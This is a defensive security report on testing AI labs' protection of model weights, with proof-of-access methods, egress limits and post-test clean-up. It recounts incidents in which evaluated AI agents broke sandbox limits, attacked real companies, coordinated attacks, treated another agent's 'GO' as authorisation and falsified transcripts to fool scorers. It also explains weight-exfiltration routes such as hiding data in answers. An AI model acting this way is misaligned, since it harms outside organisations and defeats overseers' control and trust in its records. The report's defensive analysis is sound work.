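If the report doesn't mention something, that is weak evidence either way, especially since OpenAI's account may be incomplete. In *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, published in The Straits Times, Reuters reported that independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller had found that agents had been probing Hugging Face in May. Researchers told Reuters that this appeared to go beyond what OpenAI had described. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the May event and was continuing its review.

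### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires risky code written by models to run in more strongly isolated sandboxes. It has put separate network controls around the sandboxes and the clusters that support them, so that one broken barrier should not open a path to the internet. It is also restricting or replacing the shared services that agents can reach.

OpenAI now also requires software to monitor the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when the model uses tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. At the Black Hat security conference in August, an OpenAI speaker said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security" (Axios, *OpenAI says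 its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*, 2026).

According to OpenAI, its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But during the investigation, OpenAI used hindsight to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. If the current monitors include those improvements, which were based on this incident, they may do worse on future ones.

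### Tests run by Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. It found six in which the models had broken into real systems. The six runs made up three incidents, each affecting a different organisation. Irregular, a testing firm used by several laboratories, had provided the test environments.

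The models had to find a hidden piece of text on a fictional company's network. Anthropic told them they had no internet access, but they did, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between it and Irregular. Neither company noticed until the review. In one incident, Claude attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name. In another, it published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. In the last, it broke into a company's web application after failing to reach its assigned target.

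In the most serious attack, on the company with the matching name, the models extracted credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic did not identify them until late July. At first it could contact two of the three organisations, and neither had detected anything.

OpenAI disclosed a separate case in which one of Irregular's tests was misconfigured and gave OpenAI's models internet access. Here too, a fictional target shared its name with a real domain, and a model attacked the real website, according to the part of OpenAI's post quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who tracks these cases. The same mistakes therefore affected two of Irregular's clients.

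Meta said that its model had exploited a flaw in a third-party service during a test, and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Its statement, reproduced in Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), did not name the victim. Citing unnamed sources, Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had also changed the victim's internal systems. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) then wrote a letter questioning Meta's containment and how the company authorises weaker safeguards during tests.

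The last reported case involved Google's Gemini model. Willison quotes a news report that Gemini hacked three companies in May, again in a test run by Irregular, and that Google confirmed it.

Irregular accepts that internet access was "unintentionally made available" in its environments, in a statement quoted by CyberScoop. It also told Semafor that this was not a "sandbox escape" (*Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026). The distinction is fair, though it made little difference to the organisations the models attacked. OpenAI's agents had to break through a barrier to attack Hugging Face, whereas the models in Irregular's tests used a connection that somebody had left open.

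Anthropic's statement is more reassuring about model weights than OpenAI's. Anthropic's evaluations ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems, and the company reports that Claude did not "exfiltrate itself". Meta and Google have confirmed break-ins at outside companies, but this does not show whether Meta's or Google's own weights were at risk.

### How AI testers differ from human testers

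Human testers agree to rules of engagement, and one who ignores them can lose a job or go to prison. No contract binds an AI model, and a background check on one would be meaningless. The developer can bind the testing firm by contract but has to control the model through training, instructions and technical barriers. AI agents don't pose some of the risks that human testers do. They have no debts that could motivate theft, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that an agent tried to sell what it took.

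AI models may not keep to written limits, although the incidents involving Anthropic's models are a poor test of this. The models' instructions set no limits on where to look for the hidden text and wrongly stated that they could not reach the internet. Even so, the three models responded differently to signs that a target was real. Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its malicious software on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. An unreleased research model stopped once it worked out that its target was real. A human tester would know the year and could phone the control team if unsure whether a target was real.

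The OpenAI agents provide stronger evidence. One noted that attacking Hugging Face was "potentially outside intended scope" but continued. Another waited until a different agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. Some refused to take part, but Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main attack quickly joined in. Forlini notes that OpenAI has not published the instructions it gave the agents, so outsiders can't tell how clearly it stated the limits.

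Written instructions seem to help. In later tests, OpenAI found that models could become over a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it ran them with ChatGPT's standard instructions and supporting software. But instructions need to work on nearly every copy of the model, because one agent that ignores them can find a way out and share it with the rest.

Perhaps the biggest difference from a red-team exercise is the number of agents. A red-team exercise usually involves a handful of people whom the control team knows by name. OpenAI's experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, according to Wijk and colleagues. Roughly 1,200 of them found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They shared stolen credentials and divided up the work, and some abandoned their own tasks to gather information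 for the others. At this scale, even a low failure rate can cause harm. In Anthropic's review, only about one in 23,500 of the runs examined ended in a break-in, but three organisations were harmed.

One advantage of agents over people is that they leave a detailed record of their commands and often of their reasoning. But Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, always on a small scale. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than human investigators. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The two findings may concern different records, but a developer would be wise to check any transcript against network logs that the agents can't alter. Transcripts may also contain secrets that the agents captured, so they need protection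 too.

### From model evaluations to security tests

These incidents are only indirect evidence about the risk to weights. The laboratories were measuring hacking ability on practice targets, and the published accounts do not describe anyone asking a model to look for weights or any model taking them. A security test would also normally have rules of engagement and a control team watching for trouble, whereas the Irregular tests lacked even a correct description of the network.

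The laboratories have also tightened their controls. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It has since promised to monitor more continuously and check its vendors more rigorously, and it suggests that clearer instructions about which systems were in scope might have prevented some of the problems. OpenAI has made more extensive changes, which is appropriate after an intrusion into its own network.

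Model evaluations and security tests may not stay separate for long. OpenAI plans to have its own AI agents attack its research environment continuously, and it advises other organisations to do the same. This makes sense as a defence, because attackers will have similar agents and people can't recheck a changing network every day. But it also means directing many agents to attack the kind of systems that OpenAI's models compromised by accident in July.

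Many precautions for human testers, such as short-lived credentials and machines that the developer controls, would still work for AI agents. Vetting and contracts would not, so the developer would need stronger technical limits to compensate. The agents should have no credentials that can open a store of weights, and they should not be able to change the network rules that confine them. The developer should also be able to stop every copy at once, in much less time than it takes to move the weights out.

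## Proving access to weights without copying them

Testers who reach a store of model weights have to prove it to the control team. Copying the weights out would prove it, but would also be the theft the developer fears. Some smaller proofs reveal nothing about the model. They don't show whether the weights could have left the network, but the developer can test that separately with worthless data.

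### Why testers copy data

Security testers normally copy some of the data they reach as proof of access. A tester who breaks into a customer database may put ten rows in the report, with the names blacked out. If the report had only a screenshot of a folder, the manager who has to pay for the fix could argue that the attack would have failed at the last step.

Red-team testers also copy data because a thief would. If they stop once they can see the weights, the defenders have no chance to notice a large transfer. A developer that follows RAND's advice on manual extraction attempts needs some way to test the transfer step.

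With ten rows of a database, the harm is small. With weights, a complete proof is a complete model.

### How staging adds risk

A large model's weights usually fill many files, on storage that may have no direct route to the internet. A thief would therefore stage the files before moving them out, which means gathering them on a machine with enough free disk space and an outside connection. The thief might also encrypt the files there and split them into pieces to make the transfer less noticeable. Testers who imitate the thief faithfully do all this with the real weights.

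Testers may get the weights through a program that has already decrypted them. Until they encrypt the files again, the staging machine holds a readable copy. The access rules that protect the original also don't cover this copy, which might be on a research server where forty people have accounts. Under the rules described in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), for example, an employee who needed the weights had to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expired automatically.

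If the server has a nightly backup, the backup copies the weights too, and that copy remains after the testers delete the staged files. The people who run the backups have no reason to suspect that they are storing model weights.

Transferring the weights to a testing firm gives thieves another chance to steal them. Someone who has already broken into the firm's server gets the weights when the firm does, and if a cloud folder has the wrong setting, anyone who finds its address can download them. OpenAI's agents exposed some of Hugging Face's private data in a similar way.

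### Transfer times and egress limits

The weights of a model with 1.05 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits. Transferring them takes 2 hours 20 minutes at one gigabit per second, or 23 hours 20 minutes at 100 megabits per second. At two bytes per parameter, the size and the times double. Real transfers are somewhat slower, but someone could still copy the weights out before the next working day.

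An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected network in a given time. If the cap were 50 gigabytes a day, the defenders would have 21 days to notice the same weights leaving.

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* points out that model weights are unusually large for secrets. It suggests that a developer might therefore be able to cap the total data leaving its inference servers tightly enough that even an intruder who controlled every server could not get the weights out, while customers still received their answers. Smaller secrets, such as a dissident's emails or a program's source code, would fit under almost any practical cap. The cap has to apply to the total across all servers because an intruder could otherwise take a small piece of the weights from each of thousands of them.

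Anthropic introduced such a limit on outgoing traffic in 2025. If the system detects a suspicious amount of traffic, it can block the transfer. *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the announcement that accompanied the longer report, highlights the limit among more than 100 security controls as more specific to protecting weights. To set up the limit, Anthropic had to work out how data was leaving its internal systems, and it found that this improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

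In May 2025, Anthropic called these controls preliminary and experimental, and gave no figure for the limit. It expected that the limit would over time become low enough to make undetected theft of the weights very difficult, even for an intruder who had otherwise compromised much of its network. It also thought it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

A test that requires a full copy of the weights conflicts with an egress limit. Testers on a two-week contract can't wait 21 days for the copy to finish, so the control team may be tempted to lift the limit for an afternoon. A real intruder who is already inside and can use the same path could finish stealing the weights in that time. Defenders told to ignore the testers' large transfer may also ignore the intruder's.

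The control team can restrict the exception to one machine and one destination. This helps, but the testers have just shown that an outsider can take over that machine. Somebody also has to restore the limit afterwards. Exceptions accumulate even without tests. In 2025, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the work it still had to do.

Lifting the limit on outbound data also makes the test uninformative. A successful copy would show only that the weights can be copied out when the main obstacle is removed, which the developer could have worked out from the file size and connection speed.

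### What each proof shows and reveals

The Penetration Testing Execution Standard, a public guide for the industry, already has a rule for data too sensitive to take away. Its *Post Exploitation* section covers what testers may do once they have broken into a machine. If a law regulates the data they find, the client should supply the systems that hold what they collect, and such data "may not be downloaded and stored" on the testers' own systems. Instead, "only proof of access will be shown", such as file permissions, file names and the number of records.

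The rule was written for data such as personal records, and weights may not count as legally regulated data. But a developer can add the rule to its own rules of engagement and name weights explicitly. The reason for the rule applies at least as strongly to weights, because a developer can't recall a stolen copy.

The possible proofs differ in how much they show and in what a thief would gain from them:

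| Proof | What it shows | What it reveals if it leaks |
|---|---|---|
| File listing | The testers found the store and can see what is in it | Names and sizes of models, including unreleased ones |
| Permissions | An account they control is allowed to read the weights | Which account is worth stealing |
| Marker from the control team | They can read a file kept beside the weights | Nothing about the model |
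| Answers to a hash challenge | They can read randomly chosen parts of the weights | Practically nothing |
| Sample of weights | They can read that part and take it out | A fragment of the model, and perhaps its design |
| Full copy | They can read all the weights and take them out | The whole model |

A file listing that includes file sizes lets anyone who sees it estimate how many parameters an unreleased model has. It is also weak evidence that a tester could read the weights, because many systems let users see the names of files they can't open.

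Permissions are better evidence, and the control team can check them without the testers' help by looking up what the captured account is allowed to do. But an account with permission to read the file might still be unable to use it, because a firewall might block the account from that machine or the account might have no access to the decryption key.

Before the test, the control team places a marker, a small file containing a random phrase, beside the weights. Testers who can repeat the phrase must have read the file or got the phrase from someone who had. The marker needs the same permissions and encryption as the weights; otherwise, reading it doesn't show that the testers could read the weights. Whoever places the marker needs authority to write to the store and must keep the defenders from learning of the test.

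Copying even a small sample of the weights can be risky. A megabyte is about a millionth of the example model and useless for running it. But some weight file formats begin with an index of every component's name and dimensions, so a careless tester who copies the first megabyte may take part of the architecture. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, because it is small enough for an engineer to memorize and many more employees need to know it.

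For most tests, a marker and a check of the account's permissions should be enough. If the developer disputes that the testers could have read the weights themselves, it can ask for stronger proof without asking for a sample of them.

### A keyed-hash challenge

A hash function turns any amount of data into a short digest, and even a tiny change to the data produces a completely different digest. A keyed hash also includes a secret in the calculation, so computing the digest requires both the secret and the data. A control team can use a keyed hash to check that testers can read the weights while the weights stay where they are.

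The following example is constructed, using the model from the transfer calculation:

1. The developer treats the 1.05 terabytes of decrypted weights as 1,050,000 numbered blocks of one megabyte each.
2. When the testers report that they can read the weights, the control team picks 460 block numbers at random, generates a new secret and sends them both.
3. On the machine they have broken into, the testers run a program that reads those blocks into memory. For each block, it computes a digest from the secret, the block's number and the block's contents. It saves nothing to disk.
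4. The testers send back the 460 digests. At 32 bytes each, they come to 14,720 bytes, about one 71-millionth of the size of the weights.
5. The control team compares them with digests computed from the developer's own copy.

The secret has to be new each time because storage systems often keep digests of their files to detect damage, and testers who found those digests could otherwise answer without reading any weights. Because the test uses the decrypted contents, testers who can reach only the encrypted files will fail, as they should.

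Block size matters too. A one-byte parameter has only 256 possible values, so someone who knew the secret could recover a single parameter from its digest by trying them all. A megabyte of parameters has far too many possible combinations to try.

The number 460 comes from research on a different problem. *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, 2007) describes a way for customers of a storage company to check that it still has their files without downloading them. The company might be hiding a data loss, or might have deleted rarely opened files to resell the space, so the customer asks about a random selection of blocks.

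A longer version of the work, Ateniese, Burns and colleagues' *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, gives the formula. Suppose a file has *f* blocks, of which *x* are missing, and the customer asks about *c* of them. The chance of hitting at least one missing block is:

1 − (f − x)/f × (f − x − 1)/(f − 1) × … × (f − x − c + 1)/(f − c + 1)

Each fraction is the chance that the next block drawn is intact, given that all the earlier ones were. In the researchers' example, the file has 10,000 blocks, 100 of them (1%) are missing, and the customer checks 460 blocks. The chance of catching the company is just over 99%.

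In a security test, the missing blocks correspond to blocks that the testers can't read. Testers who claimed to have access to all the weights but could read only 99% of them would have about a 1% chance of answering all 460 questions correctly. For a large file, the chance of catching a false claim is close to 1 − (1 − x/f)^c, where x/f is the unreadable share of the file and c is the number of questions. Because this doesn't depend on the file's size, 460 questions work about as well for a million blocks as for 10,000. With one-megabyte blocks, the program has to read only 460 megabytes.

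Sampling is worse at finding small gaps. If the testers can't read 0.1% of the blocks, 460 questions will reveal the gap only about 37% of the time, and the control team would need about 4,600 questions to detect it 99% of the time. Ateniese and colleagues solved this for stored files by adding redundant data, so that a customer could repair small losses. A developer has little reason to add such data to its weights for a test, and an intruder who can read 99.9% of a model is already a serious problem.

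A small gap in access can still be worth finding if it is one particular file. Suppose the weights are in 200 files of equal size and one has stricter permissions than the others. Random sampling would miss that file about one time in ten. The control team can avoid this by asking for at least one block from every file.

An automated job inside the protected store can compute the correct answers. It would be foolish to give the control team access to the weights for that purpose. The job can run during the test, or it can run beforehand and prepare several sets of questions and answers, which the control team keeps hidden from the testers.

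Ateniese and colleagues designed a scheme that avoids the problem in another way. The owner computes a tag for each block of the file in advance and stores the tags with the file. The owner can later check an answer using a small, fixed amount of information, without a copy of the file. This suits a customer who has deleted the original. A developer still has its weights, so the simpler keyed hash is enough.

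Correct answers to the challenge don't show how the testers reached the weights. They might have used a copy from an old backup, or persuaded an employee to run the program. The control team should check the weight store's access records for reads at the time of the challenge. If the records show no such read, either the testers used another copy or the store fails to log some reads, and the developer needs to find out which.

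The challenge also can't stop a dishonest tester from copying the weights, because someone who can read 460 random blocks can probably read the rest. But once the control team accepts digests as proof, honest testers no longer need a copy, and any large transfer of weights breaks the rules of engagement.

### Testing the way out with filler data

Testers who pass the challenge have shown that they can read the weights. They may still be unable to exfiltrate them, because the egress limit might stop them or the defenders might cut the connection. To find out, the developer can have the testers generate 1.05 terabytes of random data on the machine from which a thief would send the weights, then try to send it out. Because the data is random, intercepting the transfer would not expose the weights.

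The filler should go to a server that the developer owns but has not put on any list of approved destinations, since a thief's server would not be on one. The egress limit stays on because the test is meant to check whether the limit works.

The most useful result is how much data left before somebody stopped the transfer. At one gigabit per second, at most 37.5 gigabytes, less than 4% of the example model, would leave if somebody stopped it within five minutes. A response as slow as OpenAI's in July 2026 would come after all the filler had left.

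The filler data needs to be the same size as the weights because a smaller transfer might finish before it reaches a limit on the daily total. A successful ten-gigabyte transfer doesn't show that a larger set of weights could get out.

Using filler makes the test less realistic. A thief would have to read a terabyte from the protected store, which might set off an alarm, but the testers generate the filler elsewhere. The hash challenge doesn't make up for this, since reading 460 megabytes may be too little for anyone to notice. Random data also lacks the file format and number patterns of real weights, which some security tools might recognise. This matters less if the thief would encrypt the weights first, because encrypted data looks random too.

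A decoy file would restore much of what a test loses when testers can't copy the weights. Before the test, the developer could place a file in the protected store with the same size, format, encryption and permissions as the real weights, but containing the random parameters of an untrained model. The testers could then find it, stage it and send it out as a thief would. The decoy takes up about a terabyte of storage. The untrained model's dimensions should be invented so that they don't reveal the real architecture. The rules of engagement must identify the decoy exactly, because testers who took the real weights by mistake would have stolen the model.

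Testing with filler or a decoy reveals little about whether the developer would catch a thief who takes the weights slowly. At 50 gigabytes a day, the theft would outlast many testing contracts. The testers can send filler just below the limit for a few days and see whether anyone asks about it, but they can't show whether someone would have noticed in the third week.

A filler test also covers only the paths it uses. *Defending against model weight exfiltration*, a summary of research on this problem, notes that developers can cap many channels, including remote logins and outgoing server logs, at small transfer sizes. They can't do the same to the channel that carries answers to customers, because it has to handle a lot of data.

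*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker who controls an inference server could smuggle out the weights by hiding pieces of them in the model's ordinary answers. An egress limit high enough to allow the answers also allows the hidden data. The paper proposes verifying the server's output as a defence, which also helps to find bugs in how the model is running.

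According to the summary, verification can cut the hidden data to less than 0.5% of what the channel carries, for example from one terabyte a day to five gigabytes. Stealing the weights in the example would then take 210 days instead of about 25 hours. Developers could test this defence by having testers hide random data in answers sent to test accounts. Sending a large block of filler through another channel would not test it.

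### An exfiltration test with invented personal data

Testers can learn a lot by stealing worthless data, as a US government watchdog has shown. *The U.S. Department of the Interior Needs To Better Protect Data Stored* (2024), by the department's Office of Inspector General, describes a week-long test of a cloud system that held sensitive details about tens of thousands of federal employees. The department was supposed to have software that recognised such details in outgoing traffic and blocked them.

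The testers used a public web tool to generate fictitious personal records that looked valid to the department's security software. They worked from a virtual computer inside the system, using an account with no special privileges, and installed no extra tools. They made more than 100 attempts to send out batches of 100, 1,000 or 10,000 records by well-known methods. More than 30 million records, totaling over a gigabyte, left the system.

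The department's software blocked none of the attempts, and its analysts did not recognise any of them as malicious. The testers watched the department's logs and incident tracker throughout, so they could tell that nobody had reacted. The rules of engagement allowed the defenders to cut off the testers' computer, which would have ended the test. For the last attempt, which accounted for a gigabyte of the total, the testers stopped hiding and tried to set off an alarm, but the department did not notice that attempt either.

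One protection did work. The testers made the computer behave as if malware had infected it and try to contact dozens of known criminal servers, and every attempt failed. The department could evidently block addresses it already knew to be bad, but a thief who wanted model weights could get around this by renting a new server.

The test would need changes before a developer could use it for weights. The invented records were useful because the department's software was meant to look for patterns such as social security numbers, and encrypted weights contain no such patterns. A gigabyte is also less than a thousandth of the size of the example model, so the result is little evidence of whether limits on volume would have worked. But the department had never carried out the required regular tests of these controls, and the inspector general found the failure without putting anyone's real details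 at risk in the transfers.

According to a footnote, the department gave the testers a copy of the system to avoid disrupting its work, and the copy contained the same data as the original. (An appendix describes the tests as taking place in the production environment, so it is unclear how separate the copy was.) A developer that cloned its weight store in the same way would create another full set of weights before the testers logged in. A clone is a sensible place to run a risky test only if the developer fills it with decoys instead of real weights.

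## Removing tools, accounts and changed settings after a test

Much of what testers set up during a test keeps working after it ends. These leftovers, known as residual access, include accounts, keys, tools and weakened settings. Defenders may ignore them because they can attribute anything odd on a machine to the test.

### What stays behind

| Leftover | How a later intruder could benefit |
|---|---|
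| Implanted software | It already runs inside the network and carries out commands sent from outside |
| Accounts | No real employee owns them, so nobody notices when a stranger logs in |
| Keys and tokens | They work without a password, often from any machine, until someone cancels them |
| Scheduled tasks | They can bring back deleted software or run a file that the intruder has replaced |
| Firewall exceptions | They admit traffic from addresses that the testing firm may since have given up |
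| Disabled alerts | The intruder can copy data without setting off the alarm |
| Internet domains | Whoever buys a lapsed domain may receive connections from forgotten implants |
| Test applications | They often run code on request and have weak protection, because someone built them for temporary use |

The control team creates some of these leftovers. It may have opened the firewall or muted an alert, and if it placed a marker or decoy in the weight store, it needed permission to write there. The testers' notes won't include changes they didn't make, so a clean-up based only on those notes will miss them.

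Leftover permissions are probably a greater danger to model weights than leftover software. Security programs scan for implants and may eventually find one that the testers forgot, but activity from an account with valid permission to read the weights looks like an employee's normal work.

### The signing key in OpenAI's package service

The closest documented case is OpenAI's July 2026 incident, in which agents under evaluation attacked the company's own systems and Hugging Face. Although nobody had authorised the attacks, the agents left behind the same kinds of things that human testers do.

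The service that supplied the agents with software packages used tokens to recognise its users. It signed each token with a secret key and trusted any token with a valid signature, so anyone with the key could forge an administrator's token. On 13 July, agents exploited a flaw to run code on the service, stole the key and forged one.

Six days later, a different unreleased model found what they had left. In a separate evaluation on 19 July, agents searched a part of the service's cache that anyone could read without logging in. They found the encrypted signing key, the material needed to decrypt it, and code for forging tokens. They made a new administrator token, and the service accepted it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* summarises the episode, and OpenAI's technical report confirms it and adds detail.

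OpenAI points out that these agents did not need to keep an implant on the service, because they could create new credentials at any time. Deleting unfamiliar programs and accounts would therefore not have shut them out. Replacing the signing key would have done so, but OpenAI did not yet know that anyone had stolen it.

Accounts differ on how much damage followed from the key. Axios links the wider break-in to another run, in which agents exploited a flaw in Linux. OpenAI appears to say that the run that used the key gained control of the research cluster and access to the service that stored its secrets. The timeline fits OpenAI's version better, because agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43 UTC, more than an hour before the Linux attack gave them control of the underlying machine.

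The agents had left other things too. On 9 July they obtained tokens that were valid for a year, but failed to use them to gain administrator access. The same day, they got the package service to store their own program under a trusted program's name. Any machine that requested the trusted program could then have received theirs instead, including machines the agents had never accessed. OpenAI found no evidence that this happened.

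In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used to exchange messages, and shut down six sets of programs that models had started on the cluster. They also wiped and reinstalled the machines they knew were compromised, and began rebuilding the whole cluster along with its database and storage.

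On 29 July, six days after staff had reported that the research models' weights were locked down, OpenAI found another saved version from the same family, which it had missed despite searching hard for copies. This version had been receiving little traffic, and OpenAI shut it down too. There is no sign that anyone misused it.

### An open test application on Modal

The agents also exploited someone else's copy of CyberGym, a set of hacking exercises developed at the University of California, Berkeley, for AI models. The copy was hosted on Modal, a company that rents out computing power. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, said a customer had published an address through which anyone on the internet could run code in the customer's sandboxes.

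Early on 9 July, agents shared instructions for attacking the application. About five hours later they first ran code in it, and by the evening they had full interactive control of its container (the isolated environment in which the application ran). They used the container as a base for attacking Hugging Face. They passed traffic through it to hide where the traffic came from, and on 12 July they enrolled it in Hugging Face's private network, which gave them access to source code that outsiders could not reach. Modal and OpenAI both say that Modal's platform was not compromised.

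It is unclear whether the customer was still using the application or had forgotten about it. Jingxuan He, one of the researchers behind CyberGym, told Doan and Anderson in an interview for *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm* that he did not know who had set up this copy, and that many copies exist because developers use them to test their systems. The case therefore shows what an intruder can do with a test application that was left unprotected, for whatever reason.

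The main victim was Hugging Face, which had no say in how the customer had set up the application. A developer that leaves a similar application on its own research network runs a greater risk, because an intruder could start from inside that network. Test applications need a login and a shutdown date from the first day, even if the developer expects to use them for only a week.

### Cisco's exploit code and watchTowr's domains

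Test material can also end up where no tester put it. Cisco (2018) disclosed that it had shipped attack code to customers inside two families of video-conferencing products. Cisco used the code internally to check that its software contained the fix for Dirty CoW, a Linux flaw. A failure in the last quality check of the automated build process let the code into versions X8.9 through X8.11.3.

Cisco knew of no malicious use of the code and said it created no weakness that anyone could exploit, because the products already had the fix. The company found the problem through its own security testing, withdrew the affected versions and released a clean one.

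An AI developer could have the same problem on its servers. Companies usually set up new servers from an image, which is a saved copy of a machine with everything installed. If someone makes an image of a machine that still has a tester's tool on it, every server built from that image will have the tool too. The testers could then remove the tool from the machine they attacked and truthfully report that they had cleaned it, while the tool remained on the other servers.

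Outsiders can also take control of tools left behind after a test. The Hacker News' *Expired Domains* (2025) describes research published in January 2025 in which the security company watchTowr took over abandoned infrastructure that criminals' backdoors still relied on. According to watchTowr Labs' *Backdooring Your Backdoors*, the criminals had used ready-made programs that let them control a hacked web server through a browser. Some of these programs contained hidden code that reported each new installation to a domain, often one belonging to the program's author. Many of those domains had lapsed, so watchTowr registered more than 40 of them for about $20 each and recorded the incoming traffic.

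More than 4,000 live backdoors contacted the lapsed domains that the researchers had taken over. One kind of backdoor accounted for over 3,900 hacked domains, and four of the hacked systems belonged to governments, including Nigeria's Federal High Court. Another kind sent its own password unencrypted. The researchers only logged the requests and sent back an error, so they did not prove that they could have controlled every machine. In many cases they may have learned little more than where the backdoor was. They then handed the domains they had taken over to the Shadowserver Foundation, a security non-profit, so that they would not lapse again.

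These backdoors belonged to criminals, so the count doesn't show how often testers let domains expire. But a tester's forgotten implant would keep contacting its old domain in the same way. If the implant checks for a cryptographic key before running a command, the domain's new owner can't control it, but would still learn that it exists and roughly where it is.

The Penetration Testing Execution Standard requires authentication on anything testers use to keep their access, but it accepts an implant that connects back to "a known controlled system" instead. This exception is reasonable during the test, while the firm controls the system, but it allows the weakness that watchTowr found once the domain lapses. A developer should insist on authentication in every case. It should also ask where the tools came from, since watchTowr's researchers say that penetration testers also run code from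 the internet without checking it.

### What existing rules require

The most detailed legal duties apply to finance. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) governs the red-team exercises that large banks, exchanges and some other financial firms in the EU must undergo. It does not cover AI developers as such, but its restoration duties would suit them well. The control team has to consider the risk of incomplete restoration before the test starts, and has to ensure that the testers:

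- delete the passwords and keys they compromised, and tell the firm securely which accounts were affected
- deactivate their command-and-control systems
- use "scope and date kill switches", which presumably stop their software from running outside the agreed systems or after the agreed date
- remove backdoors and other malware
- have procedures for later restoring backups that might contain their tools
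- provide for notifying the firm of a potential breach.

Backups made during a test are easy to overlook. If a nightly backup ran while an implant was on the server, restoring that backup six months later brings the implant back. It may also restore an old password file or a deleted account. The developer therefore needs to keep its record of the testers' changes for at least as long as it keeps backups from the test period.

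The regulation sets minimum contents for the testers' report and for the certificate that the authority issues, but neither has to list what the testers installed and removed. Testers must also report the accounts they compromised, but the regulation doesn't expressly require the firm to change the passwords. Most firms would surely do so anyway, but a developer copying these rules into a contract should require both the list and the password changes.

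Under the Penetration Testing Execution Standard, testers should remove all programs, scripts and temporary files from compromised machines, securely if possible. They should also return changed settings to their original values, remove any backdoors, and delete the accounts they created. The standard requires them to document every change and give the client the list, clearly marking any they could not reverse.

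That list works for a single machine, but it omits replacing captured credentials, safely giving up domains and removing the exceptions the client made. In OpenAI's case, responders could have completed all four items and still faced an intruder with a working signing key.

### The order of a clean-up

Clean-up starts during the test, with a register of everything that the testers or the control team add or change. Each entry should give the machine, the time, the person responsible and how to reverse the change. For software, it should also include a hash of the file so that the defenders can search for other copies. Testers should write each entry when they make the change, because they will not remember every setting weeks later, and send the register to the control team every day.

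The testers then remove what they installed, because they know where it is and may have the only tool that uninstalls an implant cleanly. They should delete their own access last, or they could lock themselves out with software still running. They should leave the logs intact because the defenders need them for their check, and the Penetration Testing Execution Standard forbids testers to clear logs without specific authorisation.

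The defenders should check the work independently, since testers who forgot to record something will probably also forget to remove it. After a secret exercise, the developer should therefore tell the defenders promptly that it took place. The EU regulation requires the control team to tell them after the attack phase but sets no deadline, and it gives testers up to four weeks to deliver their report. That is too long to leave a forgotten administrator account in place. The developer should give the defenders the register on the last day of the test, even if the report takes another month.

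After confirming that everything listed in the register has gone, the defenders should compare the accounts, permissions, scheduled tasks and network rules on the affected systems with copies saved before the test. If they find a change that nobody can explain, they should assume that a real intruder made it until they can show otherwise. A good register lets them rule out the testers quickly.

Next, the developer replaces every credential the testers saw, including those they never used. It should do this after removing the implants, because any still running could capture the new passwords too. Replacing keys that sign other credentials is especially important, because someone who has such a key can forge an administrator's token even after the administrator's password is changed. The developer should also check that accounts and tokens set to expire have done so.

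If testers opened a store containing hundreds of secrets, replacing them all can be a lot of work. Each new secret may require a change to some program, and a mistake could take a service offline. But replacing only the secrets the testers used is risky, because their notes may be incomplete and a temporary file might contain a copy of the others. The developer can spread the work over several days, starting with any credential that could be used to reach the weights.

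Restoring settings comes next. Triggering the alert that someone muted, or trying to send worthless data past the restored egress limit, is a better check than looking at a settings page, because another rule may override what the page displays. The control team should also give up its own permission to write to the weight store, and either remove its marker and decoys or give them to the defenders to use as traps.

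Finally, the lead tester and the head of the defenders sign a closure document. It should record who removed each item and who checked it, and list anything nobody could reverse, with an owner and a deadline for each. Signing makes it harder for the testing firm and the developer each to assume that the other has dealt with a difficult item, though it doesn't prove that the register was complete.

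### An example register

The following register is constructed. The test ends on 30 April, and a real register would name a person for each item.

| Item | Owner | Expiry | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Implant on a research server | Lead tester | 30 April, through a built-in stop date | Search every machine for the file's hash |
| 2. Administrator account on the cluster | Lead tester | 30 April | Compare administrators with the list saved before the test |
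| 3. Cloud key found in an engineer's script | Cloud team | 1 May, by replacement | Try the old key and confirm that it fails |
| 4. Firewall exception for the testers' addresses | Control team | 30 April | Try to connect from one of those addresses |
| 5. Muted alert for large transfers | Control team | 30 April | Send filler data and see whether the alert goes off |
| 6. Domain of the command-and-control server | Testing firm, then developer | Renewed for five years | Confirm the owner and renewal date every year |

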